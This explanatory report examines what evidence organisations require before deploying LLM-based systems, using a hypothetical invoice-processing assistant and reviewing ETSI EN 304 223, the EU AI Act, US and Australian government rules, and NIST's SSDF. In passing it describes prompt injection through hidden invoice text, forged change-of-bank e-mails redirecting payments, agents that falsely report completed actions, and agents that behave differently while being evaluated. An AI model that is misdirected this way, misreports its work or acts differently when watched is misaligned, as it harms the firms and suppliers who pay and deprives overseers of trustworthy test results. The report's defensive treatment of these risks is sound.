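# The minimum evidence to require before putting an AI system into production

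## The decision to put an AI system into production

An AI system goes into production when an organisation moves it from trial use to real work, with real data or real consequences. Whoever decides that the system is ready needs pre-deployment evidence, which consists of the test results, documents and design facts available before it goes live. Organisations have made such decisions about ordinary software for decades and know roughly what to ask for. For systems built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply), they can find plenty of advice on how to test but few statements of what result is good enough.

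### The accounts assistant

Suppose a wholesale company wants an assistant for its accounts department. The assistant reads suppliers' e-mails and invoices, finds the matching orders in the ledger, and prepares payments for a clerk to release. It can misread a figure or prepare the same payment twice. It can also accept as genuine a fraudulent e-mail saying that a supplier has changed banks, an old trick that works on human clerks too. In an attack known as prompt injection, a fraudster can hide text in an invoice that the model mistakes for an instruction.

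A laboratory trained the assistant's language model. A software firm wrote the prompts (the standing instructions that the model receives with every task), connected the model to mailboxes and ledgers, and sells the resulting assistant. The laboratory and the software firm are developers. The wholesaler uses the assistant and is the operator, the organisation responsible for what the assistant does in its accounts. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between "providers" and "deployers". The roles can overlap. If the wholesaler's own staff rewrite the prompts or connect a second ledger, the wholesaler has also begun to develop the system.

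The clerk works with an AI system, which includes more than the model the laboratory made. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions were inconsistent about where the model ends and the system begins. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. When deciding on production, it helps to count the data sources, tools, permissions, safeguards and human reviewers as parts of the system too. The distinction can also matter in court. In China's AlienChat case, which the paper discusses, a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather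 than with the underlying model because components of their application had elicited the behaviour.

### Who decides, and what they can know

In a sales meeting, the software firm shows the assistant handling one clean invoice correctly. This meets the "demonstration bar" in *The Checking Problem* (2026), which requires one correct run on one case and is far below the paper's bar for production. The questionnaire in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) distinguishes between prototypes, pilots with a controlled group of users, and active production, in which the intended users work with the system in a live environment. At the wholesaler, though, a pilot counts as production as soon as money moves, because a wrong payment costs the same in either phase.

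The operator makes the decision, here through its finance director. The first choice, before any testing, is whether the assistant should be an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human step between them. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) recommends that the team justify in writing why something simpler will not do. It also lists conditions that rule out an agent regardless of its other merits, such as when a fixed workflow already performs adequately, when nobody can verify the outcomes, or when the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Because payments are hard to reverse, the last condition rules out an assistant that sends money by itself, while one that prepares drafts for a clerk has a better case.

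Before deployment, the finance director can learn how the assistant did on the invoices chosen for the test, which accounts and folders it can reach, and what the developers have put in writing. She will learn other things only once it is in use, including how next year's invoices differ from last year's, what fraudsters try, and whether the clerk still reads the drafts after a thousand correct ones. Automatic updates may also change the model. The Australian Government's *Deploy to a production environment*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, tells agencies to understand what these updates imply in production and what options exist for disabling them.

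Little is known about how well the evidence available before deployment predicts what happens in production. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, either because models produce inflated test results or because the test setting differs from the real one. This is a reason to make the approval temporary. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deployment decisions, defines the decision as a named authority authorising a particular configuration for a limited period and with conditions. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a similar proposal, adds that besides good test results, the organisation needs permission under law, contract and its own policy, and someone accountable who accepts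 the remaining risk. Both papers acknowledge that their proposals have not been empirically validated.

### Why a report on the model does not settle the matter

The software firm will probably hand over a test report, and much of it will cover the model's scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, an article by Singapore's AI Safety Institute dated 8 July 2026, explains that these scores are insufficient because a model that does well on a leaderboard may still fail once a developer combines it with an organisation's data, filters, retrieval components and multi-step workflows. The kind of failure also depends on the application. A general chatbot may invent a fact, a customer-service bot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may issue a wrong refund or claim to have done something it never did.

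Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the argument in a formula. Deployed behaviour *B* is a function of three things,

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *M* is the model, *S* the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, user interface) and *C* the context, including the users and the oversight. Measuring *M* alone cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference. Their illustration is a pair of clinical tools with identical models. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other must first collect the patient's history, medications and allergies, and gives no recommendation until it has them. No test of the model could tell the two apart.

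They also ran a small experiment in which three models each worked under four kinds of scaffolding. Coders who did not know which scaffolding was in use scored the 180 resulting transcripts. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how much the output helped a user check it. A prompt that explicitly asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o, an older model, stayed at 0.33. Sixty transcripts per model are few, and the experiment varied prompts, not complete products. Still, the result matters to the wholesaler because a safeguard that the software firm showed to work with one model may do nothing after a change of model.

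Even a report on the complete assistant applies only to the conditions tested. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of automated driving, where tests cover particular roads, weather and traffic, and any conclusion beyond them needs further evidence. The paper treats the users, environments and conditions of a test as part of the claim. If the software firm tested on typed invoices in English and a third of the wholesaler's invoices are photographs in Polish, the result is true but covers at most two thirds of the work.

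Systems built on the same model can also differ in their permissions. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change records, and that evaluating the model cannot justify either deployment. For example, an assistant that only answers questions about the ledger and one that drafts payments could have identical model reports.

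The wholesaler can still use the report on the model to draw up a shortlist. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that model-level tests are scalable and comparable between laboratories, unlike tests of individual deployments. The wholesaler then has to test the assembled assistant. Singapore AISI recommends that testers access the system as its users do, in an environment that reproduces the real tools, filters and memory but is isolated from live systems. Test cases should reflect the actual task, cover the known ways of failing, and include both benign and malicious inputs. Testers should measure the steps the system takes as well as the outcome. For the accounts assistant, the wholesaler needs a copy of the ledger, a dummy bank connection, and a set of its own past invoices with some forgeries among them. It also needs to check that a payment exists whenever the assistant reports having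 prepared one.

### Activities, properties and limits

An organisation can ask for three different things, which documents about AI often mix: proof that somebody carried out an activity, such as running a test; proof of a property of the system's behaviour or design, such as a low rate of wrong payments; or a limit on what the system can access or change. The table applies each to three worries about the accounts assistant. The numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.

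| Worry | Activity | Property | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster's account | The software firm ran a test with forged change-of-bank e-mails | Of 300 forged e-mails, none led to a draft payment to the new account | The payment service accepts only accounts on a list that the assistant cannot edit |
| Wrong amount | Staff compared the assistant's drafts with the clerks' | The draft matches the correct amount for at least 998 of 1,000 invoices | The payment service rejects any draft above €10,000 without a second signature |
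| Ledger data leaving the company | Outside testers tried to extract data | In 1,000 test conversations, no reply contained another supplier's data | The assistant has no means of sending messages outside the company |

Proof that a test was run is the easiest to supply and the least informative, since the forged e-mails may have fooled the assistant every time. Cuneo and colleagues make the related point that owning an evaluation tool does not show that the tool suits this use or that this agent passed. Proof that the system has a property is more useful, but it covers only the cases tested.

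A limit holds whatever the model produces, as long as something other than the model enforces it. Srivastava's example is a check on the server that rejects refunds above a set amount. A sentence in the prompt forbidding payments to new accounts is not such a limit, because it works only if the model follows it, and that needs testing. Limits need some testing too, so someone has to attempt the forbidden payment and confirm that it is rejected. Limits also don't improve the quality of the work, so an assistant restricted to approved accounts can still pay the right supplier twice.

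Srivastava's formula for expected loss, which builds on earlier work with a co-author, shows where each kind of evidence bears. For one kind of failure in a given system *A*,

E[*L*] = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*) × E[*S* | *H*, *F*],

all of it conditional on *A*. *F* is the event that the failure occurs, *H* the event that it leads to harm after the controls have acted, and *S* the size of the harm. Say the assistant drafts a wrong payment for one invoice in 500, the clerk and the payment service miss one wrong draft in ten, and each miss costs €3,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.002 × 0.1 × €3,000, or 60 cents an invoice, and €6,000 a month for a firm with 10,000 invoices a month. Tests of the assistant's accuracy inform the first factor. A list of approved accounts lowers the second, and a cap on payments lowers the third. A report on the model has nothing to offer on the clerk, the list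 or the cap.

The formula is a way to account for losses, not to forecast them, and it covers only losses that begin with a failure. Srivastava accounts separately for misuse and for harm from a system working as intended. An average can also hide a single payment large enough to bankrupt the firm.

### Why "tested" is not an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is a measurable result, set before testing, that a system must achieve before release. "The assistant has been tested" is not an acceptance criterion, because it specifies no measure or required result and would be true even of an assistant that failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes acceptance criteria as business requirements turned into measurable assertions. It recommends defining them over distributions of outcomes or over the steps an agent takes, because a single run of an agent shows little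 about the next.

Cuneo and colleagues list the parts of a complete requirement: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. The wholesaler might replace "tested" with a requirement that the assistant process 2,000 invoices drawn at random from the past twelve months and prepare at most four payments with a wrong payee or amount. The test would use version 3.2, connected to a copy of the ledger and running at month-end volume. The test report would also have to give the range of true error rates compatible with the number of errors found. The wholesaler writes all this down before the test, because a team that has already counted seven errors and is due to launch next week will be tempted to accept them.

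One overall accuracy figure is seldom enough. A system that makes four errors in 2,000 cases is 99.8 per cent accurate, but all four errors could be payments to a fraudster. Cuneo and colleagues warn that an overall accuracy score can hide a small but unacceptable set of errors, so the forged e-mails need their own criterion.

Singapore AISI acknowledges that no single pass mark suits every system, because so much depends on context, and suggests two ways of setting one. For failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall performance, developers fix the system and retest it until they find none. For other failures, the evaluator compares the system with its previous version, with similar systems, or with people doing the same work. The wholesaler can easily make the comparison with people, because it can count its clerks' mistakes. Equal error rates need not mean equal risk, however,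 because an assistant can repeat the same mistake on every invoice with the same layout, while the mistakes of ten clerks are scattered.

### The question that remains open

The wholesaler can write criteria for its own assistant. A baseline is more ambitious because it sets the minimum that every system in a stated class must show, whatever else anyone asks of it. It must specify a class (say, all assistants that prepare payments), a property or limit, and a level. The open question is which properties every system should show, and at what level, before it goes into production.

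Official bodies have come close to asking what minimum evidence to require before putting an AI system into production. On 8 January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. NIST asked how to assess the security of a particular agent system, what documentation from a model's developers would help those who build on it, and what technical means could limit an agent's access to its surroundings. The request covered only the security of agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation raised a broader question in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman that Quality Digest reprinted on 27 January. The post lists among the field's open problems how well evaluations before deployment predict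 functionality, risk and impacts afterwards.

In February 2026, a network of ten members, including the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, set out what its government institutes agreed on. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), they agreed that evaluators should test AI systems and not only models, but how to do so "remains an open question". Singapore, one of the members, gave its answer in its July article. The network's first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers methods for evaluating models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents' capabilities as a priority for later guidance.

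These texts cover how to measure, but none sets a level that every system must reach. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from the UK government's technology department (DSIT), aims to clarify the "baseline security requirements" for AI systems. The government took the code to the European standards body ETSI, whose standard EN 304 223 now contains such requirements. These are requirements for security, and an assistant that is secure against attackers can still misread one invoice in seven.

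Singapore AISI's point about context is the main argument against a common minimum level. One wrong draft in 500 may be tolerable for a wholesaler's invoices but not for hospital prescriptions. Defining the class narrowly partly answers this, since assistants that prepare payments resemble one another more than they resemble a tool for doctors. But somebody then has to compare results within the class, and Singapore AISI lists the comparability of system tests as an unsolved problem, along with benchmarks for particular sectors. If two software firms each report that 99.8 per cent of drafts were correct on their own invoices, the wholesaler cannot tell which assistant is better, or whether 99.8 per cent would be a sensible minimum for both.

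## What standards, laws and security agencies require before deployment

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, is the published text closest to a general baseline. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. It applies to all AI systems except those that academics build purely for research. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to, but a buyer such as the wholesaler can make it a condition of purchase. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the UK technology department DSIT, lists supplier requirements and procurement among the standard's intended uses.

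### What EN 304 223 requires before release

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims to follow EN 304 223 has to meet every "shall" that applies to it, but it can leave out a "should" and keep the claim. These are the provisions that bear most directly on release:

| Provision | Who | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment | shall |
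| 5.2.5-2 | Operators | Test the system before deploying it, with the developers' support | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Share their test findings with operators | should |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Document the design and the maintenance plans, and keep an audit trail | shall |
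| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Make that documentation available to operators | should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Include training data sources, intended scope, limitations, guardrails and likely failures | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again | should |

Both the software firm and the wholesaler therefore have to test. The software firm has to re-run evaluations on any released model it builds on, so it cannot just pass on the laboratory's scores. The wholesaler also cannot go live based only on the software firm's report.

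The wholesaler has only a weak claim to see that report. Developers "should" share their findings but are not required to, and they must write documentation but need not hand it over. They must, however, tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) and supply the information that operators need for their guidance to users, which has to cover limitations and potential failures (5.3.1-2 and 5.3.1-2.1). The wholesaler can therefore insist on being told that forged e-mails sometimes fool the assistant, but not that they did so in 40 of 300 tests.

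ETSI also only recommends retesting after a major update. This is a serious gap, because in an experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues the same safeguard worked with one model and failed with another. ETSI does require both parties to review the threats again when a new or altered setting creates security risks (5.1.3-1.1), and if the software firm switches to another released model, the duty to re-run evaluations applies to that model as well. But ETSI does not define a "major" update, so a firm that rewrites the assistant's prompts and keeps the same model could argue that it owes the wholesaler no new test. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to prompts, but lets them decide whether operators may see the log (5.2.4-3). A wholesaler that wants a retest after every change needs to put it in the contract.

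None of these provisions sets a pass mark. Suppose the software firm sends the assistant 300 forged change-of-bank e-mails, and 40 of them lead to a draft payment to the fraudster's account. The firm records the result and tells the wholesaler. If the wholesaler repeats the test, gets a similar figure and goes live anyway, both companies have still met every mandatory testing requirement in the table.

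They might still fail to meet provision 5.1.2-2, which comes nearest to requiring a property of the system itself. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The standard sets no threshold, so an auditor would have to decide whether an assistant that resists 260 out of 300 forgeries withstands them. It also lets the operator decide how strong the safeguards should be. The operator must choose controls after weighing several considerations, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). Two wholesalers with the same assistant and test results could therefore reach opposite decisions and both conform.

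Where a company relies on human review to reduce a risk, as the wholesaler relies on its clerk, provision 5.1.4-3 requires the developer or the operator to design, verify and maintain technical measures that support this oversight. This is useful because somebody has to check that the clerk's screen supports the review. But again, the provision doesn't specify how many wrong drafts the clerk has to catch.

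The standard also has provisions on access, including one that limits the system's permissions to what it needs to function. Meeting these provisions depends on how the system is designed, which requires evidence other than test scores.

### How anyone would check conformity

Hall describes the standard as turning principles into "clear, testable requirements". Many provisions are testable in the sense that an auditor can check whether the wholesaler ran a test or the software firm keeps an audit trail. It is harder to see how an auditor would test a requirement to "withstand" attacks without an agreed method.

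ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to evaluate AI systems against the standard's provisions. The standard already refers readers to it, but in January 2026 the British trade association techUK described it as still in development, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The delay matters more for this standard than it would for one that set numerical requirements, because the assessment method will largely decide how strict the vaguer provisions are in practice.

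ETSI (2026) announced another document, TS 104 008, on 27 January. It sets out a method for automated and continuing assessment, because ETSI considers audits at a single point in time no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. For the wholesaler, this would mean re-running checks on the assistant throughout its use instead of relying on the file that the finance director signed at launch. The wholesaler would still need to set an acceptable failure rate, because 40 failures in 300 would be no more acceptable in repeated checks than in a single one.

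The recommendation to use independent security testers is practical only if there are enough of them. During the British consultation that led to the standard, some respondents doubted that the market could supply the necessary skills. DSIT then commissioned a study of security services for AI and found a significant number on offer in the UK. Services that assess ordinary performance are also growing. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that the standards and certification body BSI had launched schemes that include the performance of large language models. The wholesaler needs evidence on both performance and security, and a performance assessment would not meet ETSI's recommendation on security testers.

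### Where the wording came from

The standard's testing provisions derive from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with its American counterpart, CISA, and agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines tell providers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as benchmarking and red teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail). They exclude tests of safety and fairness, and they do not explain how a provider can tell whether an evaluation was effective.

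The guidelines also advise providers to treat major updates like new versions, and to include automatic updates by default in every product. These recommendations conflict because automatic updates close security holes quickly but also replace the configuration that the operator tested. If the software firm's update installs itself overnight, the wholesaler starts the next morning with an assistant that nobody has tried on its invoices. To address this, the NCSC advises providers to let users preview a new model and to offer versioned interfaces, so that a customer can stay on the old version while testing the new one. ETSI kept this as a recommendation ("should") in provision 5.4.1-3.

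DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code of practice and consulted on it from May to August 2024. It received 123 responses, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80 per cent supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. Of the 104 who answered on the testing and evaluation principle, 88 per cent supported it.

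These figures measure approval of the draft text among people who chose to respond. Nobody had tested the code on systems to see whether it prevented incidents. Respondents were also much less sure that the draft gave organisations enough detail to improve security. Of 107 respondents, 45 per cent said it did, 32 per cent said it did not, and the rest did not know. The government's response incorrectly refers to "a majority" that found the detail sufficient.

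The consultation made the testing requirements less specific. The draft had four provisions on testing before deployment. Some respondents found them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The government reduced the four to two: operators shall test before deployment, and both parties should use independent security testers. It declined to add more detailed sub-provisions elsewhere because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned a separate implementation guide from the consultancy Kainos.

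Some changes made the text more demanding. The duty to re-run evaluations on released models came from respondents' suggestions. The government also added that developers should make their documentation available to operators, but only as a recommendation, because some developers might find this complicated. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory immediately, and a few asked for a certification scheme. The government declined to make the requirements mandatory immediately, citing the broad support for its own plan.

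DSIT published the final code in January 2025. ETSI issued it with few changes in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI then put a revised version through the approval procedure for European standards between September and December, and published the result as EN 304 223. The British code and the European standard have almost identical wording on testing before deployment, so their agreement is not evidence that experts in different places independently arrived at the same minimum.

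### What the security agencies advise for agents

EN 304 223 treats an assistant that answers questions the same way as an agent that moves money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, addresses agents separately. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this non-binding guidance with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

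The agencies' advice on testing is more specific than ETSI's. They say developers and vendors should base test scenarios on an analysis of likely threats, and include cases beyond the conditions for which they trained the agent. Developers and vendors should test the agent at several levels of autonomy, and vary its tools, its underlying model, its access to resources such as web search, the timing of the test and the presence of other agents. For the accounts assistant, this could mean testing it on the same forged invoices with and without access to the supplier database, and again after the software firm connects a second assistant that chases late deliveries.

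The agencies also recommend drawing out everything the agent can do. One technique they name is best-of-N sampling, in which testers give the model the same prompt several times and keep the best response. This is useful for finding hidden abilities, such as whether the agent can get round a restriction. It would mislead a wholesaler that wanted to know how reliable the assistant is, because a clerk who receives one draft per invoice cares about the typical draft and the worst one.

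The agencies advise organisations to test an agent in a sandbox (an environment cut off from live systems) before production and have a red team look for loopholes. Organisations should then give the agent access and autonomy in phases, and keep evaluating it to decide when to extend or reduce its scope. The agencies give no measure for either decision. A wholesaler following this advice might start, for example, with drafts under €500 from ten long-standing suppliers, but would have to decide for itself how many correct drafts to require before adding an eleventh.

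An appendix to the guidance lists prerequisites that organisations should have in place before they introduce agents. Most are established practice for any software: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when the job is complete, management of risks from suppliers' components, and incident response plans that staff regularly test. The appendix cites NIST's framework for secure software as one of its models. An auditor can verify many of these items by inspection, which makes them firmer than a promise to "test comprehensively". However, few buyers of a large language model could honestly claim to meet one of the prerequisites, which is to build in only components that the owner "fully understands", including the external processes that a component may trigger.

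The agencies acknowledge that their recommended tests can prove little. They write that existing methods for evaluating agents' security may be sensitive to minor changes in wording, give different results in different scenarios, and only partly capture real conditions. These limitations can leave gaps that make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". They also note that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. If so, a clean sandbox result may be partly due to the agent being tested.

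The agencies offer no measurements to support this judgement, which concerns security in particular. The wholesaler can still count how often the assistant copies the wrong amount from an invoice, because invoices, unlike fraudsters, do not adapt to the test. Red teaming is also still useful, because if testers find a sentence that gets the assistant to change a supplier's bank details, the wholesaler can act on it. But a month of failed attempts does not show that no such sentence exists.

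Because the agencies doubt the tests, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly. They also say that deployment plans should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. Read literally, this advice rules out letting the accounts assistant pay suppliers by itself. The agencies give the cautionary example of a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems and ends up approving payments for an attacker. But they do not define "low-risk", so an operator has to decide that too. A wholesaler might reasonably consider draft payments low-risk if a clerk must release them, but its bank, or a supplier whose money went astray, might disagree.

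### What laws and government rules add

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these texts for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess individuals' creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products. Article 9 requires the provider to test such a system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. For example, a provider of recruitment software might set an acceptance criterion in advance that the system may wrongly reject at most 2 per cent of qualified applicants, and that the test must establish this with 95 per cent confidence.

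The Act requires a threshold but lets the provider choose the number and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, whereas EN 304 223 would let the developer withhold those figures from buyers. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers assess their own conformity. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, whereas ETSI only recommends new tests after a major update.

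European standards now in preparation could define "appropriate" more precisely. Once the EU has approved such a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote its non-binding guide to conformity assessment while those standards were still pending. An amending law has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

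The wholesaler's assistant probably falls outside these requirements, since drafting payments to suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Even for a listed use, the provider is the one that has to test the system against thresholds. Deployers have to follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not require them to test it on their own cases before going live.

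In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency using the system must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world and complete an impact assessment. If the vendor does not give access to the model, the data or the source code, the agency must still test the system, for example by querying it and observing the answers. A private company that cannot inspect its vendor's model could adopt the same rule.

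The memorandum leaves independent reviewers and the official who accepts the risk to decide what result is good enough. It also allows waivers and exempts pilots of limited size and duration. The exemption makes it easier to learn from pilots, but a pilot that decides real benefit claims is already in production.

Australia's rules for its own government are the most detailed on what to measure. *Statement 35*, part of an Australian Government technical standard for AI, requires agencies to roll a system out in phases and verify its readiness. This verification includes all tests and covers the code, model, data and related components. The agency also records why it is deploying the system.

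In an addendum for AI agents, the Australian Government also requires agencies to test agents against unexpected inputs and to evaluate how they interact with their tools, memory and surroundings. The checks include how often each agent succeeds at its tasks, whether it stays within its access controls, whether it picks the right tool, and whether it passes accurate values to that tool. The last check would catch an accounts assistant that reads €1,250 correctly but sends 12,500 to the payment service, which a test of reading comprehension would miss.

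The addendum also describes how to score an agent. The agency assembles a "ground truth" set of inputs and the results that count as success, then compares the agent's results with it. The suggested measures include precision and recall. If the assistant flags 50 e-mails as forgeries and 40 of them are, its precision is 80 per cent. If the test contained 100 forgeries, its recall is only 40 per cent. A team that reported only the precision could give the finance director far too good an impression of the assistant. The government says that agencies can use this method, so even the written criteria for success are optional, and it sets no minimum for any score.

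The table compares the documents.

| Document | Force | Who tests | What they have to show | Threshold, and who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines, 2023 | Voluntary | Provider | An "appropriate and effective" security evaluation | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223, and the DSIT code before it | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts it | Developer and operator | That both tested; that the system withstands attacks | None; operators choose controls by their own risk tolerance |
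| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Guidance | Mainly developers and vendors; operators during use | Evaluation in varied conditions, red teaming, phased deployment | None; low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Provider | Results against measures fixed in advance; declared accuracy | Required; the provider sets it |
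| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies, for high-impact uses | The agency | Tests that reflect expected real-world results; an impact assessment | None; an official accepts the risk |
| Australian Government technical standard and addendum | "Must" and "should" criteria for government agencies | The agency | Readiness of the whole system; success rates, tool use, limits | None; agencies can write their own criteria |

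### Who should set the threshold

In all of these documents, the pass mark is either missing or set by the organisation that wants to release or use the system. One good reason for this, given by Singapore AISI, is that a suitable pass mark depends on context. Another is that the operator knows things a standards committee doesn't, such as how many invoices it receives each month and how often its clerks catch mistakes.

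A common numerical limit would also need a common test. The accounts assistant might fall for one in 300 forgeries that an intern wrote in an afternoon, and for 60 in 300 from a professional who had studied the assistant for a week. A rule that allowed at most one failure in 100 would pass it on the first test and fail it on the second, so every software firm would have a reason to choose the weaker test. The British respondents who pointed to the lack of an agreed framework for red teaming had a good argument, and the six agencies' remarks about sensitivity to wording strengthen it. Numerical limits also become outdated quickly because models and attacks keep changing, which the UK government gave as a reason for removing one detailed provision from its code.

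In the British consultation, 62 per cent of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost expected the baseline requirements to have financial or other effects on them, though few supplied figures. A mandatory level that only large companies could afford to demonstrate would harm small ones most.

The main objection is that operators do not bear all the losses. If the assistant reveals one supplier's prices to another, the supplier suffers, but the wholesaler need not consider that loss when setting its "corporate risk tolerance". ETSI uses the term "affected entities" for people and systems that are affected by AI but do not use it. They appear in the provision on help after an incident, but have no part in deciding beforehand how much risk is tolerable.

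Operators may also be unable to judge the risk. The NCSC and its partners wrote in 2023 that users, including companies that build an outside AI component into their own products, typically lack the visibility or expertise to fully understand or evaluate the risks. They concluded that providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. EN 304 223 derives from those guidelines, yet it leaves the operator to decide how much protection is enough, without guaranteeing access to the developer's test results.

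Both sides of this argument could accept a duty to write down the threshold before seeing the test results. Differences between organisations are a reason to let them choose different thresholds, but not to let them choose afterwards, which EN 304 223 does not prevent. The AI Act shows that legislators can require a threshold without setting its value. The same rule would add little work for the wholesaler, which has to run the tests anyway, and would leave a record that its auditor, its insurer or an injured supplier could later examine.

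A written threshold can still be too lenient. A software firm could decide in advance to accept 40 successful forgeries out of 300, and its system would pass with that result. Under the AI Act, an authority could dispute whether that threshold was appropriate to the system's purpose, but if the system is not on the high-risk list, only the customer can object.

Requirements for a narrower class of system would ease part of the problem. ETSI plans a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI, with "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Its listed subjects are deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so for assistants that draft payments it would help mainly with data leaks.

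## How the evidence differs from that for secure software

Organisations that buy ordinary software have a fairly settled list of documents to ask a supplier for, and the wholesaler could send the same list to the firm that sells the accounts assistant. Most of the documents would be useful. They would show which components the assistant contains, who can change its code and how the firm deals with security flaws, but not whether the assistant reads invoices correctly or whether a sentence hidden in an invoice can redirect a payment.

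### What secure software development asks for

In the United States, much of this list goes back to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022), which gathers established practices into four groups and gives each group an aim. The last column of the table adds examples from the software firm.

| Group | Aim | At the software firm, for example |
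|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | People, processes and tools are ready for secure development | One named manager answers for every release |
| Protect the software | Nobody tampers with the software or gets at it without permission | Only three engineers can change the code that talks to the ledger |
| Produce well-secured software | Releases contain as few vulnerabilities as possible | A second engineer reviews every change |
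| Respond to vulnerabilities | The firm finds what it missed, fixes it and prevents a repeat | After fixing a leaked password, engineers search for the same mistake elsewhere |

"Vulnerabilities" here include insecure settings, mistaken assumptions about whom to trust and outdated risk analyses, as well as bugs in the code. The framework lists outcomes for organisations to aim for but not how to reach them. Souppaya and colleagues say that it is not a checklist, and they leave each organisation to define terms such as "well-secured". They recommend setting criteria for security checks and recording every approval, rejection and exception. A firm could decide, for instance, not to release anything with a known vulnerability of critical severity. This is a full acceptance criterion, and ordinary software firms can apply it because they share agreed scales for severity.

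The practices produce records that a buyer can ask to see. One is the software bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, including the components inside other components. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the wholesaler can check the list to see whether its assistant contains it. Other records include notes from code reviews and the results of vulnerability scans, in which a program searches the software for known flaws. The supplier can also sign an attestation, a statement that it followed the required practices. The framework suggests requiring such records in the contract, along with data on where each component came from and a way to check that nobody has altered it.

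Version 1.1 is due for replacement. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) came out as a draft on 17 December 2025, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. In April, the draft was still the newest entry on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page.

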